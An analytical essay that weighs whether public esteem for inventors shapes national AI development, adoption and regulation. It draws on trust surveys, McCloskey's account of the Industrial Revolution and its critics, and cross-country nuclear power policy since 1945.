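# Public attitudes toward innovators and how countries develop, adopt and regulate AI

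## What the claim says and what would test it

Some societies give prizes and flattering biographies to the people who invent, build and sell new technology, while others treat them with indifference or suspicion. Scholars have long argued about whether these attitudes affect economic growth. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, for example, credits the Industrial Revolution largely to a new respect for merchants and inventors. In the 2020s the same question arose about artificial intelligence (AI). A country that admires its technologists may build AI sooner, adopt it faster or regulate it more loosely than a country that distrusts them. Or admiration may make little difference, and these outcomes may depend on money, skills and computer chips.

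The strong form of the claim is that esteem or suspicion toward technologists determines how a country develops, adopts and regulates AI. If so, two countries with the same attitudes should handle AI in roughly the same way even when one is much richer, and a country whose attitudes change should start to handle it differently. The weak form is that attitudes are one influence among several. It requires only that attitudes have some effect after accounting for income, education and other factors, so it is easier to believe and much harder to refute. The main question for the weak form is how large the effect is.

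Politicians and commentators often talk as if the strong form were true. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and President Donald Trump's AI adviser, said he feared a "fit of pessimism" and warned that 1,200 different state laws could make the United States lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), published the same month, argued that public trust and safety, not speed, would decide the contest. The two arguments draw very different lessons for policy, but both treat public attitudes as a major cause of the outcome.

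Sacks's evidence was a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. These figures measure opinions of the technology, not of inventors, AI companies or the officials who oversee them.

### Four attitudes that can diverge

Esteem for innovators is the respect a society gives to people who invent, build or sell new technology. Trust in AI means being willing to rely on AI systems. Trust in AI companies means believing that they will behave honestly and carefully. Trust in regulators means believing that public authorities can and will restrain those companies.

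Marta, a hypothetical survey respondent, is a pharmacist who reads biographies of engineers and hopes her daughter will start a technology company. She won't let a chatbot check a prescription because one once gave her a wrong dose. She suspects the firm behind it would hide a fault if it could, but she has dealt with the medicines regulator for twenty years and thinks it does its job well. A pollster would class her as an enthusiast after asking about inventors, but as a sceptic after asking whether she trusts AI. Asked whether the government should regulate AI, she would say yes, partly because she expects the regulation to work. An analyst could easily misread that answer as hostility to technology.

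In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Confidence in social media predicted a favourable answer. With other answers held constant, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could predict an unfavourable one. They describe two opposite ways in which institutions might matter. People may welcome AI because they trust the authorities to steer it, or because they distrust the authorities and hope a machine will be less corrupt. The two can't be distinguished from the survey data, so we can't assume that trust in regulators always pushes opinion of AI in the same direction.

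*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) found that trust in the national government, parliament and legal system is 28 to 45 percentage points higher in Denmark than in Romania. Yet Romanians score slightly higher on trust in AI, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Two countries can't establish a rule, but they are enough to show that a country's trust in its institutions is a poor stand-in for its trust in AI.

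Even "trust in AI" covers several things. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) measured 934 people's trust in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) on a three-part scale. People with higher overall scores used the tools more often. But when the researchers analysed the three parts together, higher scores on one of them were associated with less frequent use. A different choice of questions could therefore have reversed the finding.

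### Building, using and limiting harm

A country's AI trajectory has three parts: building advanced AI, using AI, and limiting its harms. These need to be measured separately because a country can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a small rich state may train no important models while most of its office workers use foreign ones.

The obvious measures of AI development are the number and quality of advanced models a country's developers release, the computing capacity they control, and where leading researchers choose to work. A few firms can dominate all of these, so national averages of public opinion may be only weakly related to them.

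AI use is usually measured by the adoption rate, the share of people, workers or firms that use AI in a stated period, but the ranking of countries can depend on the survey question. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks about generative AI in the past three months and finds much higher use among Danes than Romanians. KPMG and the University of Melbourne ask about AI of any kind and find slightly higher use among Romanians. Lucau and colleagues point out that KPMG's online panels in emerging economies include too many educated, urban and young people.

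Computer logs don't depend on what people remember or admit to. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, used Microsoft's records to estimate AI use in 147 economies. They multiplied the share of Microsoft users who use AI by the share of the population with a desktop device, then scaled the result up to account for phones. Where unusually few people let Microsoft collect their data, as in parts of Europe, they blended the national figure with the world average, so a country with half the average opt-in rate gets half its estimate from the world average. If people who distrust technology companies are also the ones who refuse to share data, the method will be least informative about the countries where distrust is strongest.

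Harm is the hardest to measure. Counting laws shows what legislators intended but little about enforcement. Counting accidents makes countries look worse if they use AI a lot or if their journalists and regulators look for problems, so a fair comparison needs to measure harm per unit of use in countries with similar reporting. Researchers can also test for over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output without checking it as much as its error rate warrants. They plant errors in the output and count how many people catch them.

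### From attitudes to outcomes

Esteem could affect these outcomes through people's careers, through their willingness to use AI, or through what governments feel permitted to allow.

The economist William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, set out the logic of the career route. He assumed that every society has ambitious and inventive people, but that societies differ in where these people put their effort. They tend to avoid activities that bring little wealth or bring "social disgrace", and the economy may suffer as a result. In ancient Rome, a man of honourable status could grow rich from land, moneylending or political office. Much of commerce and industry fell to freedmen, former slaves who carried a stigma for life. Baumol thought this helped explain why Rome made so little practical use of the technology it had.

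Rome is a suggestive case but a weak test, and Baumol himself called such evidence less than conclusive. Office brought a great deal of money as well as honour, so we can't tell how much the disgrace mattered by itself. Cicero, by reputation an honest governor, made 2.2 million sesterces from governing Cilicia, more than three times what he thought would pay for a year of luxury. In modern evidence, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, links childhood exposure to innovation with becoming an inventor. The effects were specific to gender and to the type of technology, which suggests they come from role models or personal networks more than from good schools. This supports the idea that social surroundings steer people into invention, but it doesn't show that a country's attitudes do, because a child can know an inventor even in a country that thinks little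 of them.

The career route would gain support if the number of able graduates going into AI rose after public regard for the field improved, while pay stayed the same. It would lose support if entry into the field tracked salaries and visa rules regardless of public attitudes, or if a country's leading AI builders had mostly grown up in places with quite different attitudes.

For the route through use to work, admiration for the maker has to become trust in the product, and that trust has to lead to use. In Marta's case, the first step fails. To test the second, researchers would follow the same people over time and see whether those whose trust rises go on to use AI more. Widespread use without trust would count against this route, and there is some evidence of that. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that participants kept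 using chatbots that made mistakes. They weighed what the tool let them do against the likely consequences of an error, and many never settled whether they trusted it. Non-use can also reflect attitudes other than distrust of the product or suspicion of innovators. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Pew Research Center surveys, noted that 60% of American adults who do not use chatbots attributed this to lack of interest rather than lack of access or ability.

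### Legitimacy and government permission

The third route is through legitimacy, the general belief that an activity, or the authority that permits it, is rightful and acceptable. The most widely used academic definition comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). It defines legitimacy as a shared perception or assumption that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some socially constructed system of norms, values and beliefs (quoted in Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, *Organizational Legitimacy*, 2016). Suchman distinguished three reasons people may accept an organisation: it serves their interests, they approve of it morally, or they take it for granted.

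Suchman, who is also one of Deephouse's co-authors, later recommended dropping the word "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation. Status is about honour, and so is close to esteem, while legitimacy is about being appropriate. *Beyond validity cues*, in the Journal of Management Studies, gives the example of a private company that runs a public vaccination centre. The company may do the job as well as a public agency would, but people may still wonder whether it is the right kind of organisation for the task. Similarly, a public might admire an AI company's engineers but object to their software deciding who receives welfare payments.

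Deephouse and colleagues argue that legitimate organisations go about their business largely unquestioned, while those whose legitimacy is disputed have less freedom and are watched more closely. They mention genetically modified food as an example of disputed legitimacy.

Governments need legitimacy too. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) distinguished two arguments for obeying a government's decisions. In the input-oriented argument, which is based on consent, people should obey because the decisions express their own preferences. In the output-oriented argument, which is based on results, they should obey because the decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals and markets cannot. Relying on consent has risks because the search for wide agreement can block any effective solution, and simple majority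 rule can override a minority's interests. A government that relies on results needs courts, rights and elections to stop it from serving itself. Scharpf later gave results priority, arguing that solving such problems is what justifies government. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third source of legitimacy, the openness and accountability of the decision-making process.

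For AI, consent and results differ partly in timing. A government that depends on consent should hold back while the public is hostile, whereas one that depends on results can permit a system early and hope that benefits such as shorter hospital queues will change people's minds. Permissive policy and favourable opinion will eventually occur together in both cases, but in the second the policy comes first.

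If the permission route is right, opinion should move first, and governments should then tighten or loosen their rules, most of all where opinion moved furthest. The route is weak if governments ignore hostile majorities, or if lobbying and military rivalry predict the rules better than opinion does. Regulation may also create trust. Lucau and colleagues report that in KPMG's statistical model, trust in AI was linked much more strongly to confidence in how companies and governments handle AI (0.62) than to knowledge and training (0.11). That is a correlation, but it fits poorly with the idea that rules are simply a product of pessimism.

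### Confounding and reverse causation

A confounder is a third factor that affects both attitudes and outcomes. It can make them look causally linked or hide a link that exists. National income is the most likely confounder here. The example below uses six invented countries.

| Country | Income per head | Worried about AI | Use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | $60,000 | 50% | 44% |
| Belmark | $60,000 | 60% | 40% |
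| Corland | $60,000 | 70% | 36% |
| Dunmar | $6,000 | 20% | 18% |
| Estova | $6,000 | 30% | 14% |
| Farrowa | $6,000 | 40% | 10% |

In the rich countries, an average of 60% of people are worried and 40% use AI, compared with 30% and 14% in the poor countries. A straight line fitted to all six countries shows use rising by almost six points for every ten-point rise in worry, as if worry encouraged people to use AI. Within each income group, however, use falls by four points for every ten-point rise in worry. Income produces the misleading overall pattern because richer people in this example have more computers and desk jobs, and also hear more about what AI might do to those jobs.

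AI use is strongly linked to national income. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and national income per head, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The United States and Denmark used AI less than their incomes would predict. Misra and colleagues list public sentiment as one possible reason, along with education, workplaces and regulation. Any effect of attitudes has to appear in such differences between a country's actual AI use and the level its income predicts.

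Even when countries have equal incomes, causation may run in reverse, with AI use changing attitudes. Suppose Corland's employers give every worker an AI account. Use rises from 36% to 44%, people find the tool helpful, and worry falls from 70% to 50%. Both figures now match Arvenia's. A researcher who sees only the later figures may well conclude that low worry caused the high use.

A single survey cannot establish whether trust in AI leads to use or use leads to trust. In *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026), which covered 1,254 students and university staff, trust predicted use about as strongly as use predicted trust (coefficients of 0.106 and 0.108). Experiments provide better evidence, and *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one from July 2023. It gave 1,041 British adults three reading and writing tasks and randomly assigned them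 to work with or without ChatGPT. Those in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or to want government limits on it. So use can change attitudes, including attitudes to policy, within half an hour. The experiment does not show whether the change lasts, and everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account.

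The effect may also be narrow. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), some of the 220 participants held a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023. The conversation reduced fear of that chatbot and of familiar applications such as medical AI, but not of more speculative uses, and it did not raise hopes for AI's effect on society.

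A pattern among countries also need not hold among the people in them, which matters here because the routes through careers and use concern individuals. Flanders and Nungsari found that, among individuals, optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. Yet the group of countries with the least such optimism (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the highest average share with a favourable view, at 65.7% of those who gave an opinion. Some of that may reflect who had heard of AI.

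Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to admire their inventors. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor suddenly enough to reveal its effect. After a reactor accident, for example, public esteem for nuclear engineers can collapse in a week while national income and the number of trained engineers stay the same. If policy then changes quickly, neither income nor the number of engineers is a likely cause. But an accident also gives people accurate information about the danger, and a government that closes its reactors may be responding to that information rather than to any loss of esteem.

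## Esteem for inventors and the Industrial Revolution

The fullest argument that respect for innovators can change a country's fortunes is McCloskey's account of north-western Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. She argues that the Dutch and the British, and later the Americans and the French, began to talk about the bourgeoisie (merchants, manufacturers and other people in business) as dignified and free, and that modern economic growth was the result. She made the case in a book, *Bourgeois Dignity*, and summarised it in an online essay of the same name (Cato Unbound, 2010).

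On this account, the new respect replaced a very old contempt. The economist Donald Boudreaux, in a debate on Liberty Fund's website, writes that people before the seventeenth century honoured warriors, landowners and clergy but looked down on traders for making their living from profit.

### The size of the rise and the rival explanations

McCloskey starts with how much richer people became. In 2010 prices, she puts average income at about $3 a day worldwide in 1800, and at over $100 a day in the countries that have since accepted commercial innovation. Her more cautious estimate is that real income per head rose sixteenfold. In *A Kirznerian Economic History of the Modern World* (2011), she goes as high as a hundredfold, arguing that ordinary statistics miss improvements in quality. Ron Baker's admiring *Book Review* of *Bourgeois Dignity* gives the example of antibiotics, which for a few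 dollars now cure infections that once killed the very rich.

The size of the rise does much of the work in the argument. Moving land and workers to better uses makes a country somewhat richer, but McCloskey thinks such gains are far too small to explain even a sixteenfold increase. Other supposed causes fail because they existed for centuries in societies that never industrialised. These are some of the main explanations she rejects:

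| Rival explanation | McCloskey's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Saving and investment | People had always saved, and most growth since 1800 came from innovation |
| Foreign trade | Merchants had traded on a large scale across the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean for centuries |
| Secure property | China had it for millennia, and ancient Rome had laws of property and contract |
| Coal | China used it to make porcelain, while Sweden still made some iron with charcoal in the 1960s |
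| Conquest and exploitation | Strong countries had always robbed weak ones |
| Science | China and the Islamic world once led in science, and industry made little use of it before the late nineteenth century |

Science is the hardest to dismiss of the rival explanations for the Industrial Revolution. McCloskey (2009), in *Science, Bourgeois Dignity, and the Industrial Revolution*, points out that practical tinkerers made steel cheap, and that the cost of iron fell for a century before anyone fully understood the chemistry of the blast furnace. British income per head grew by a factor of 2.63 between 1820 and 1900, and by 2.88 between 1900 and 1980. McCloskey concludes that nearly half of the growth up to 1980 came before science mattered much to industry. That is correct for proportional growth, but only about a quarter of the absolute increase in income had come by 1900, because the later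 growth started from a much higher income.

After rejecting rival explanations, McCloskey points to the new dignity and liberty of people in business in Holland and England between 1600 and 1800. She insists that both were needed. In Cato Unbound's *Humanomics*, a reply to her critics, she cites the history of European Jews from 1800 to 1945 as a terrible example of legal liberty without dignity. She argues that a society that despises its merchants and bankers will eventually endanger their liberty and their lives.

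### The output equation

*Bourgeois Dignity* also puts the idea into a form that economists would recognise, which *Book Review* quotes:

Q = I(D, B, R) × F(K, sL)

Q is national output. F is an ordinary production function, which relates an economy's inputs to its output. K is physical capital and land, L is raw labour, and s adjusts labour for education and skill. I is innovation, which depends on the dignity society gives innovators (D), their liberty (B), and the rent or profit they can make from innovating (R).

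If a country doubles its capital, land and skilled labour while innovation stays the same, its output roughly doubles. To get sixteen times the output from the same inputs, innovation has to rise sixteenfold. This is why McCloskey thinks an explanation of modern growth has to be an explanation of innovation.

The equation expresses her hypothesis but doesn't test it. It has no unit for dignity (D) and no estimate of how much innovation (I) rises with it. Economists usually measure innovation's contribution as the growth left after accounting for capital and labour. A large remainder shows that innovation rose a great deal, but not whether dignity, liberty or profit raised it.

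A review from the Independent Institute interprets the equation in a way that suggests a test. It treats respect as a kind of reward, a "dignity return" that rose for business and fell for soldiering and landowning, so more people went into business. This is the career route again. Its effect can't be isolated in eighteenth-century Britain, though, because by McCloskey's own account liberty rose along with dignity.

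### Mokyr and the culture of useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, also believes that a change in ideas made modern growth possible, but he thinks it happened among a much smaller group of people. *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her* (Spolaore, 2019) reviews the argument of his book *A Culture of Growth*. Between 1500 and 1700, scholars across Europe formed a community known as the Republic of Letters, in which they shared their findings openly and checked one another's work. They came to believe that people could understand nature and should use that understanding to improve production.

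Mokyr concedes that the discoveries of Galileo and Newton had no direct effect on textiles or iron, the leading industries of the time. But science did contribute to the early steam engine, chlorine bleaching, navigation and protection against smallpox, and these successes persuaded people that it could be useful. Mokyr also thinks science explains why growth continued. Skilled craftsmen can improve a technique by trial and error, but they eventually run out of things to try, whereas people who know why the technique works can keep improving it. In his view, earlier bursts of invention died out because nobody had that knowledge.

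McCloskey replies that knowledge was useless until the wider society honoured the people who applied it. She notes that the French had brilliant aristocratic scientists, while British science was more practical and British engineers learned on the job. Still, she admits that the issue is complicated and that there is "not much in the difference" between Mokyr's account of the Enlightenment and her own.

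Mokyr's and McCloskey's accounts differ greatly on how public attitudes affect invention. If Mokyr is right, a country can be highly inventive even when most of its people care little about inventors, as long as a small community of scholars and craftsmen has the right habits and can talk freely. We could then learn almost nothing about a country's capacity to invent from a national opinion poll. If McCloskey is right, the views of shopkeepers, landowners and members of parliament matter too.

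### When Britain began to honour its inventors

Both accounts hold only if attitudes changed before growth began. McCloskey dates the new respect for traders and innovators to around 1720, the time of Daniel Defoe's novels. She also cites the *Gentleman's Magazine*, which printed an elaborate diagram of a washing machine in January 1752, and a 1753 essay in which Samuel Johnson defended "projectors", the promoters of new schemes. Johnson warned that if everyone discouraged such people, there would be no progress in the arts. But he was defending projectors against ridicule and contempt, which suggests that these attitudes were still common.

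That reading fits *Heroes of Invention* (2007), the historian Christine MacLeod's study of British inventors' reputation from 1750 to 1914. MacLeod finds the Victorians' veneration of inventors remarkable because earlier generations had disparaged them. The leading example is James Watt, who patented his main improvement to the steam engine in 1769 and died in 1819. Admirers raised money for a statue of him from 1824 until it went up in 1834.

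The honours therefore came too late to encourage the inventors who began the Industrial Revolution. Mine owners in Northumberland were already using Thomas Newcomen's engines to pump out water in the 1740s. But the honours came before most of the rise in British incomes, and could have helped sustain invention. McCloskey cites an earlier essay in which MacLeod argued that the campaign for Watt's monument drew attention to new technology and improved attitudes to it. This fits McCloskey's view that each generation has to renew its respect for innovators.

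Twentieth-century growth is harder to explain by esteem for inventors. In *Les inventeurs, héros déchus du progrès technique*, a review of MacLeod's book, Jarrige (2008) recounts how the celebrated inventor gave way to the anonymous scientist, and how the image of the sorcerer's apprentice then cast doubt on technical progress itself. Yet British incomes grew slightly faster between 1900 and 1980 than in the previous eighty years, so fame for individual inventors can't have been essential by then. McCloskey could answer that business in general kept its dignity, but that would be a much broader kind of esteem than statues measure.

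Britons put up statues of inventors partly out of gratitude for new machines, but liberals, poorly paid scientists and radical craftsmen also used the inventor's reputation for their own causes. These included challenging the power of the aristocracy and the idea that Britain's heroes should be soldiers. The number of monuments therefore partly reflects a struggle between social classes. The inventor's status was also open to dispute. MacLeod's *Heroes of Invention* devotes one chapter to a radical critique of Watt's fame and another to the workers' own heroes.

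### Why would attitudes change?

Economic historian Gregory Clark agrees with McCloskey that incentives alone can't explain modern growth. But in Cato Unbound's *Why Economics MUST Explain the Modern World*, he objects that she doesn't explain why attitudes changed. If respect for business was just an intellectual fashion, he argues, it could have appeared at any time in the 10,000 years since people took up farming. It could also disappear again, which would end modern prosperity.

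Clark adds that people often do things that their society disapproves of. Many Americans believe that burning fossil fuels endangers the planet, yet oil companies have little trouble hiring talented engineers. This directly challenges the career route, and I think it is the more damaging of his two points, because even if we knew why attitudes changed, we would still have to show that they changed what people did. The example is limited, since oil companies pay well and may have to pay more because of their reputation. That is consistent with McCloskey's equation, in which profit can make up for a lack of dignity.

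Clark's medieval evidence also suggests that the old contempt for trade, if it was general, did not hold families back for long. Tax lists from Suffolk in 1377 to 1381 include many traders, craftsmen and merchants. By 1500, surnames such as Smith and Baker were common enough at Oxford University for him to conclude that the descendants of such people had almost fully joined the elite.

Clark attributes the Industrial Revolution to a slow process of cultural and perhaps genetic selection. Over thousands of years, he argues, people in societies like England became more patient, harder-working and less violent, because those with such traits left more descendants. McCloskey replies that the innovator's social standing and political liberty changed, not his genes. Such a slow process also does not easily explain sudden growth. China's economy started growing rapidly within a few years of the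 reforms that began in 1978, and its people can't have evolved new habits in that time.

McCloskey's reply in the debate was mostly about coal, wages and trade, and did not address timing. Her 2009 draft offers a partial answer, tracing the new respect for the bourgeoisie to a series of religious and political upheavals: the Reformation in Germany in 1517, the Dutch revolt of 1568, and the English revolutions of 1642 and 1688. This would explain why attitudes changed, but it also weakens the claim that attitudes drove innovation. Revolutions change laws, parliaments and taxes as well as opinions, and any of these might have encouraged innovation.

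### Institutions and the limits of elimination

The economist Douglass North argued that institutions explain why some countries grow rich. He defined institutions as the constraints people create to structure their dealings with one another, from constitutions and property law to customs and taboos. In *Dignity and Development*, Williamson uses this broad definition to fit McCloskey's theory that dignity caused growth into North's. He reasons that if customs are informal institutions, so is dignity, and McCloskey has identified one of the ways institutions cause growth. Williamson also suggests that trade may have changed how people talked about business by exposing them to new ideas. In that case, trade would be a cause of growth after all, through its effect on attitudes.

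McCloskey objects to merging norms with rules. *Why Neo-Institutionalism Can't Explain the Modern World* (McCloskey 2010) criticizes North for treating customs only as constraints on a selfish person, when they also give people's lives meaning. *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment* (McCloskey 2024) describes the person in economic models as a "vending machine" who reacts but never creates. *Max U versus Humanomics* (McCloskey 2015) separates rules from norms, which people can bend and argue about, and says that the rules against bribery are probably the same in Sweden and India. McCloskey (2021) compares institutions to oxygen, which is necessary for life but does not explain why a particular person is the way she is.

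The dispute is partly about definitions, but it is also about whether attitudes change before policy and growth or after them. McCloskey says that China in 1978 and India in 1991 began to give business people dignity and liberty, and then grew. In China, at least, the visible change was that the Communist Party tolerated private farming and small firms, which then flourished. It is much less clear whether ordinary Chinese people admired entrepreneurs by then, and they may have started to only after some of their neighbours got rich.

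Bakeev (2018) sensibly argues that McCloskey's theory better explains the enormous rise in incomes that came with modern growth, while the institutional approach better explains why similar countries that have already industrialised differ in income. Most countries that now differ over AI have already industrialised, so even if McCloskey is entirely right about 1800, differences in esteem for innovators may not explain much about how these countries differ over AI.

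The form of McCloskey's argument is also a problem. She describes the case in *Bourgeois Dignity* as "negative": the materialist explanations don't work, so dignity and liberty might. An argument by elimination is only as good as its list of possible causes, and this one assumes that each cause acted alone. Coal and inventors may do little separately but could do a great deal together, and finding coal in China and inventors in Italy would not rule out that combination. Boettke's sympathetic reading, in *A Behavioral Approach to the Political and Economic Inquiry into the Nature*, shows the problem. On that reading, science, trade and better institutions all contributed to growth, and a shift in opinion allowed them to do so. If so, opinion was one necessary cause among several, and we can't credit it with the whole sixteenfold rise.

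Dignity also does not easily pass the tests that McCloskey applies to rival explanations. By her own account, the Dutch honoured merchants before the English did, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Osaka had merchant academies in the late seventeenth century, but Japan did not industrialise until after 1868. McCloskey attributes the delay to Japan's conservative rulers, so her explanation again depends partly on political permission.

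### Measuring culture and invention

A positive case needs a measure of attitudes that doesn't depend on which quotations a historian chooses. Klein argues in *McCloskey's Narrative and Jurisprudence* that word frequencies in digitised books support McCloskey. Such frequencies can show that people wrote more about a subject, but not whether they wrote about it with respect.

*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution*, by Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun, Austin Kennedy and Jared Rubin, analyses 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. The researchers used software to group words that tend to appear together, then used those groups to estimate how much each work dealt with religion, science or political economy. They also measured how far its language expressed a belief in progress. The language of science began to separate from that of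 religion in the seventeenth century, and scientific works became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. Works about industry, especially those that combined science with political economy, were more progress-oriented from the seventeenth century onwards.

The timing is consistent with a cause of the Industrial Revolution, and the study is better evidence than a few passages from Defoe and Johnson. Its findings fit Mokyr's argument at least as well as McCloskey's, since an author can believe in useful machines without especially respecting the people who sell them. The study covers only one country, and authors there may have written hopefully about industry because they could already see it improving, or because such writing sold well in a growing market for practical books. A similar analysis of Dutch and French books could show whether the same language appeared in places that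 industrialised later.

Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni found that more religious countries and American states have fewer patents per head, both with and without adjustments for other factors. Their paper *Religion and Innovation* (2015) examined individuals' attitudes, using World Values Survey data from 1980 to 2005. It compared five measures of religiosity with eleven indicators of openness to innovation, such as attitudes to science, new ideas and risk. Across 52 statistical specifications, more religious people almost always had less favourable views of innovation, even after adjustments for age, education, country and denomination.

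These comparisons are between people in the same country, so national income can't explain the second result. But the survey recorded what people thought, not whether they invented anything, and the patent figures can't show the direction of causation. In the three economists' theoretical model, causation runs both ways, because scientific discoveries weaken religious belief and religious majorities may get governments to block discoveries. The relationship between religion and science isn't fixed, however. McCloskey notes that British theologians embraced Newton's physics in the eighteenth century and used the clock as a metaphor for God's design.

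Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland came closest to testing the effect of esteem itself. In *Individualism, Innovation, and Long-Run Growth* (2011), they theorized that individualist cultures reward personal achievement with social status as well as money, which gives people more reason to innovate. They measured individualism with an index that the psychologist Geert Hofstede had built from surveys of IBM employees around the world, and found that more individualist countries were more innovative and richer. In a 2010 working paper on culture and the wealth of nations, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in individualism, about the gap between Venezuela and Greece, increases income by 60 to 87%.

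Wealth might make people individualist, so Gorodnichenko and Roland needed a source of cultural differences that wealth could not have produced. They used blood types. Parents pass on both genes and values, so a population with a similar mix of blood types to a highly individualist country, such as Britain, is likely to have a culture closer to that country's. Blood types do not directly affect productivity. If individualism is the only link between blood types and income, the method estimates the effect of individualism on income.

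That condition may well fail. Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg found that the Industrial Revolution spread first to populations more closely related to the English. They think this happened because related populations found it easier to learn from and imitate one another, not because they shared a lasting English trait. If so, the blood-type method would attribute to individualism growth that came from copying British machines. Hofstede's index also doesn't measure attitudes toward inventors, so even a perfect estimate of individualism's effect wouldn't show how much of that effect came from inventors' status.

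## Nuclear power since 1945: how countries with similar reactors took different paths

Nuclear power allows a closer comparison than the Industrial Revolution, because the countries that came to disagree about it began in similar circumstances. In the early 1970s France, the United States, West Germany and Sweden were rich democracies with capable engineers, and most of the reactors they were planning were cooled by ordinary water. In *Nuclear Politics*, the sociologist James Jasper (1990) noted that French, Swedish and American policies were still very similar during the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974.

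By the late 1980s, the countries' nuclear programmes differed widely. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), France got 70% of its electricity from reactors in 1988, slightly more than it had planned in 1974, while West Germany got 34% instead of a planned 47%. American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. Sweden had finished nearly all of its programme, but only after a 1980 referendum in which every option envisaged eventually closing the reactors.

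### From shared hopes to conflict

The early promises about nuclear power came from the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the next year Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". As Ebinger recounts in *Three Strikes and Out* (2011), commercial nuclear power got a major boost in 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a commercial-scale plant. Throughout the 1960s, the main political parties in Western Europe and North America supported nuclear power.

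The consensus broke down in the 1970s, just as the oil crisis was persuading governments to build more reactors. France announced a huge programme in 1974, and protesters began to occupy building sites. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Malville. The protest ended in a violent clash with the police, and the French movement never fully recovered. In West Germany a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in early 1975. The police removed them, but several thousand people came back, and the plant was never built. Nuclear power became an election issue in Sweden, where in 1976 the anti-nuclear Centre Party led the coalition that ended more than forty years of Social Democratic government.

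By 1985 the United States had 90 reactors and France had 43, according to Makarin, Qian and Wang's *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), though France had less than a quarter of the US population. West Germany had about twenty reactors and Sweden had twelve.

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared what 18 countries planned with what they built before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Here are the results for five of them, with Kolb's scores for protest, for conflict between and within political parties, and for how many openings the political system gave to outsiders:

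| Country | Planned reactors lost | Opponents minus supporters, 1978–84 | Protest (0–8) | Party conflict (0–3) | Openness (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0% | −14 points | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | 7.6% | −4 points | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| West Germany | 34% | −4 points | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| United States | 40% | +1 point | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Austria | 100% | +1 point | 4 | 2 | 3 |

France and West Germany had equally strong protest movements, but only West Germany lost any of its planned reactors. Public opinion is not a much better predictor of what countries did. Swedes and West Germans were about equally favourable to nuclear power, and Americans and Austrians were about equally divided, yet the countries in each pair took different paths.

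### Austria's finished plant

Austria had completed its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf near Vienna, when the Social Democratic government held a referendum on whether to switch it on. Ministers expected to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear generation, and the plant never produced electricity.

Kolb regards the result as something of an accident. The conservative People's Party took no official position, but its chairman and most of its other leaders argued publicly for a no vote. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

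Austria would have had nuclear power if one voter in 200 had switched sides in the 1978 referendum. The same would have been true, with no change in public opinion, if Kreisky had opened the plant without a vote. Austrians became some of the firmest opponents of nuclear power in Europe only after the referendum had settled the policy, and nobody could have predicted this from the near tie.

### Public attitudes and the standing of engineers

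Across all 18 countries, attitudes predict outcomes to some extent. Kolb found a rank correlation of 0.57 between public hostility and the share of planned reactors lost, compared with 0.63 for conflict among politicians and only 0.11 for openness.

But Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had only plans to give up, which made abandoning nuclear power easier. Without those four countries, the correlation for hostility fell to 0.43 and the one for openness rose to 0.51. Fourteen countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Kolb also used polls from 1978 to 1984, after France had launched its programme, so the French may have come to favour nuclear power because they already had it.

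Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that public opinion generally followed the success or failure of a country's nuclear programme, because people come to accept what they can't change. In 1978 opponents outnumbered supporters by two percentage points in France, while supporters led by 24 points in Italy and three in Denmark. By 1987 supporters were slightly ahead in France, but opponents led by 46 points in Italy and 49 in Denmark.

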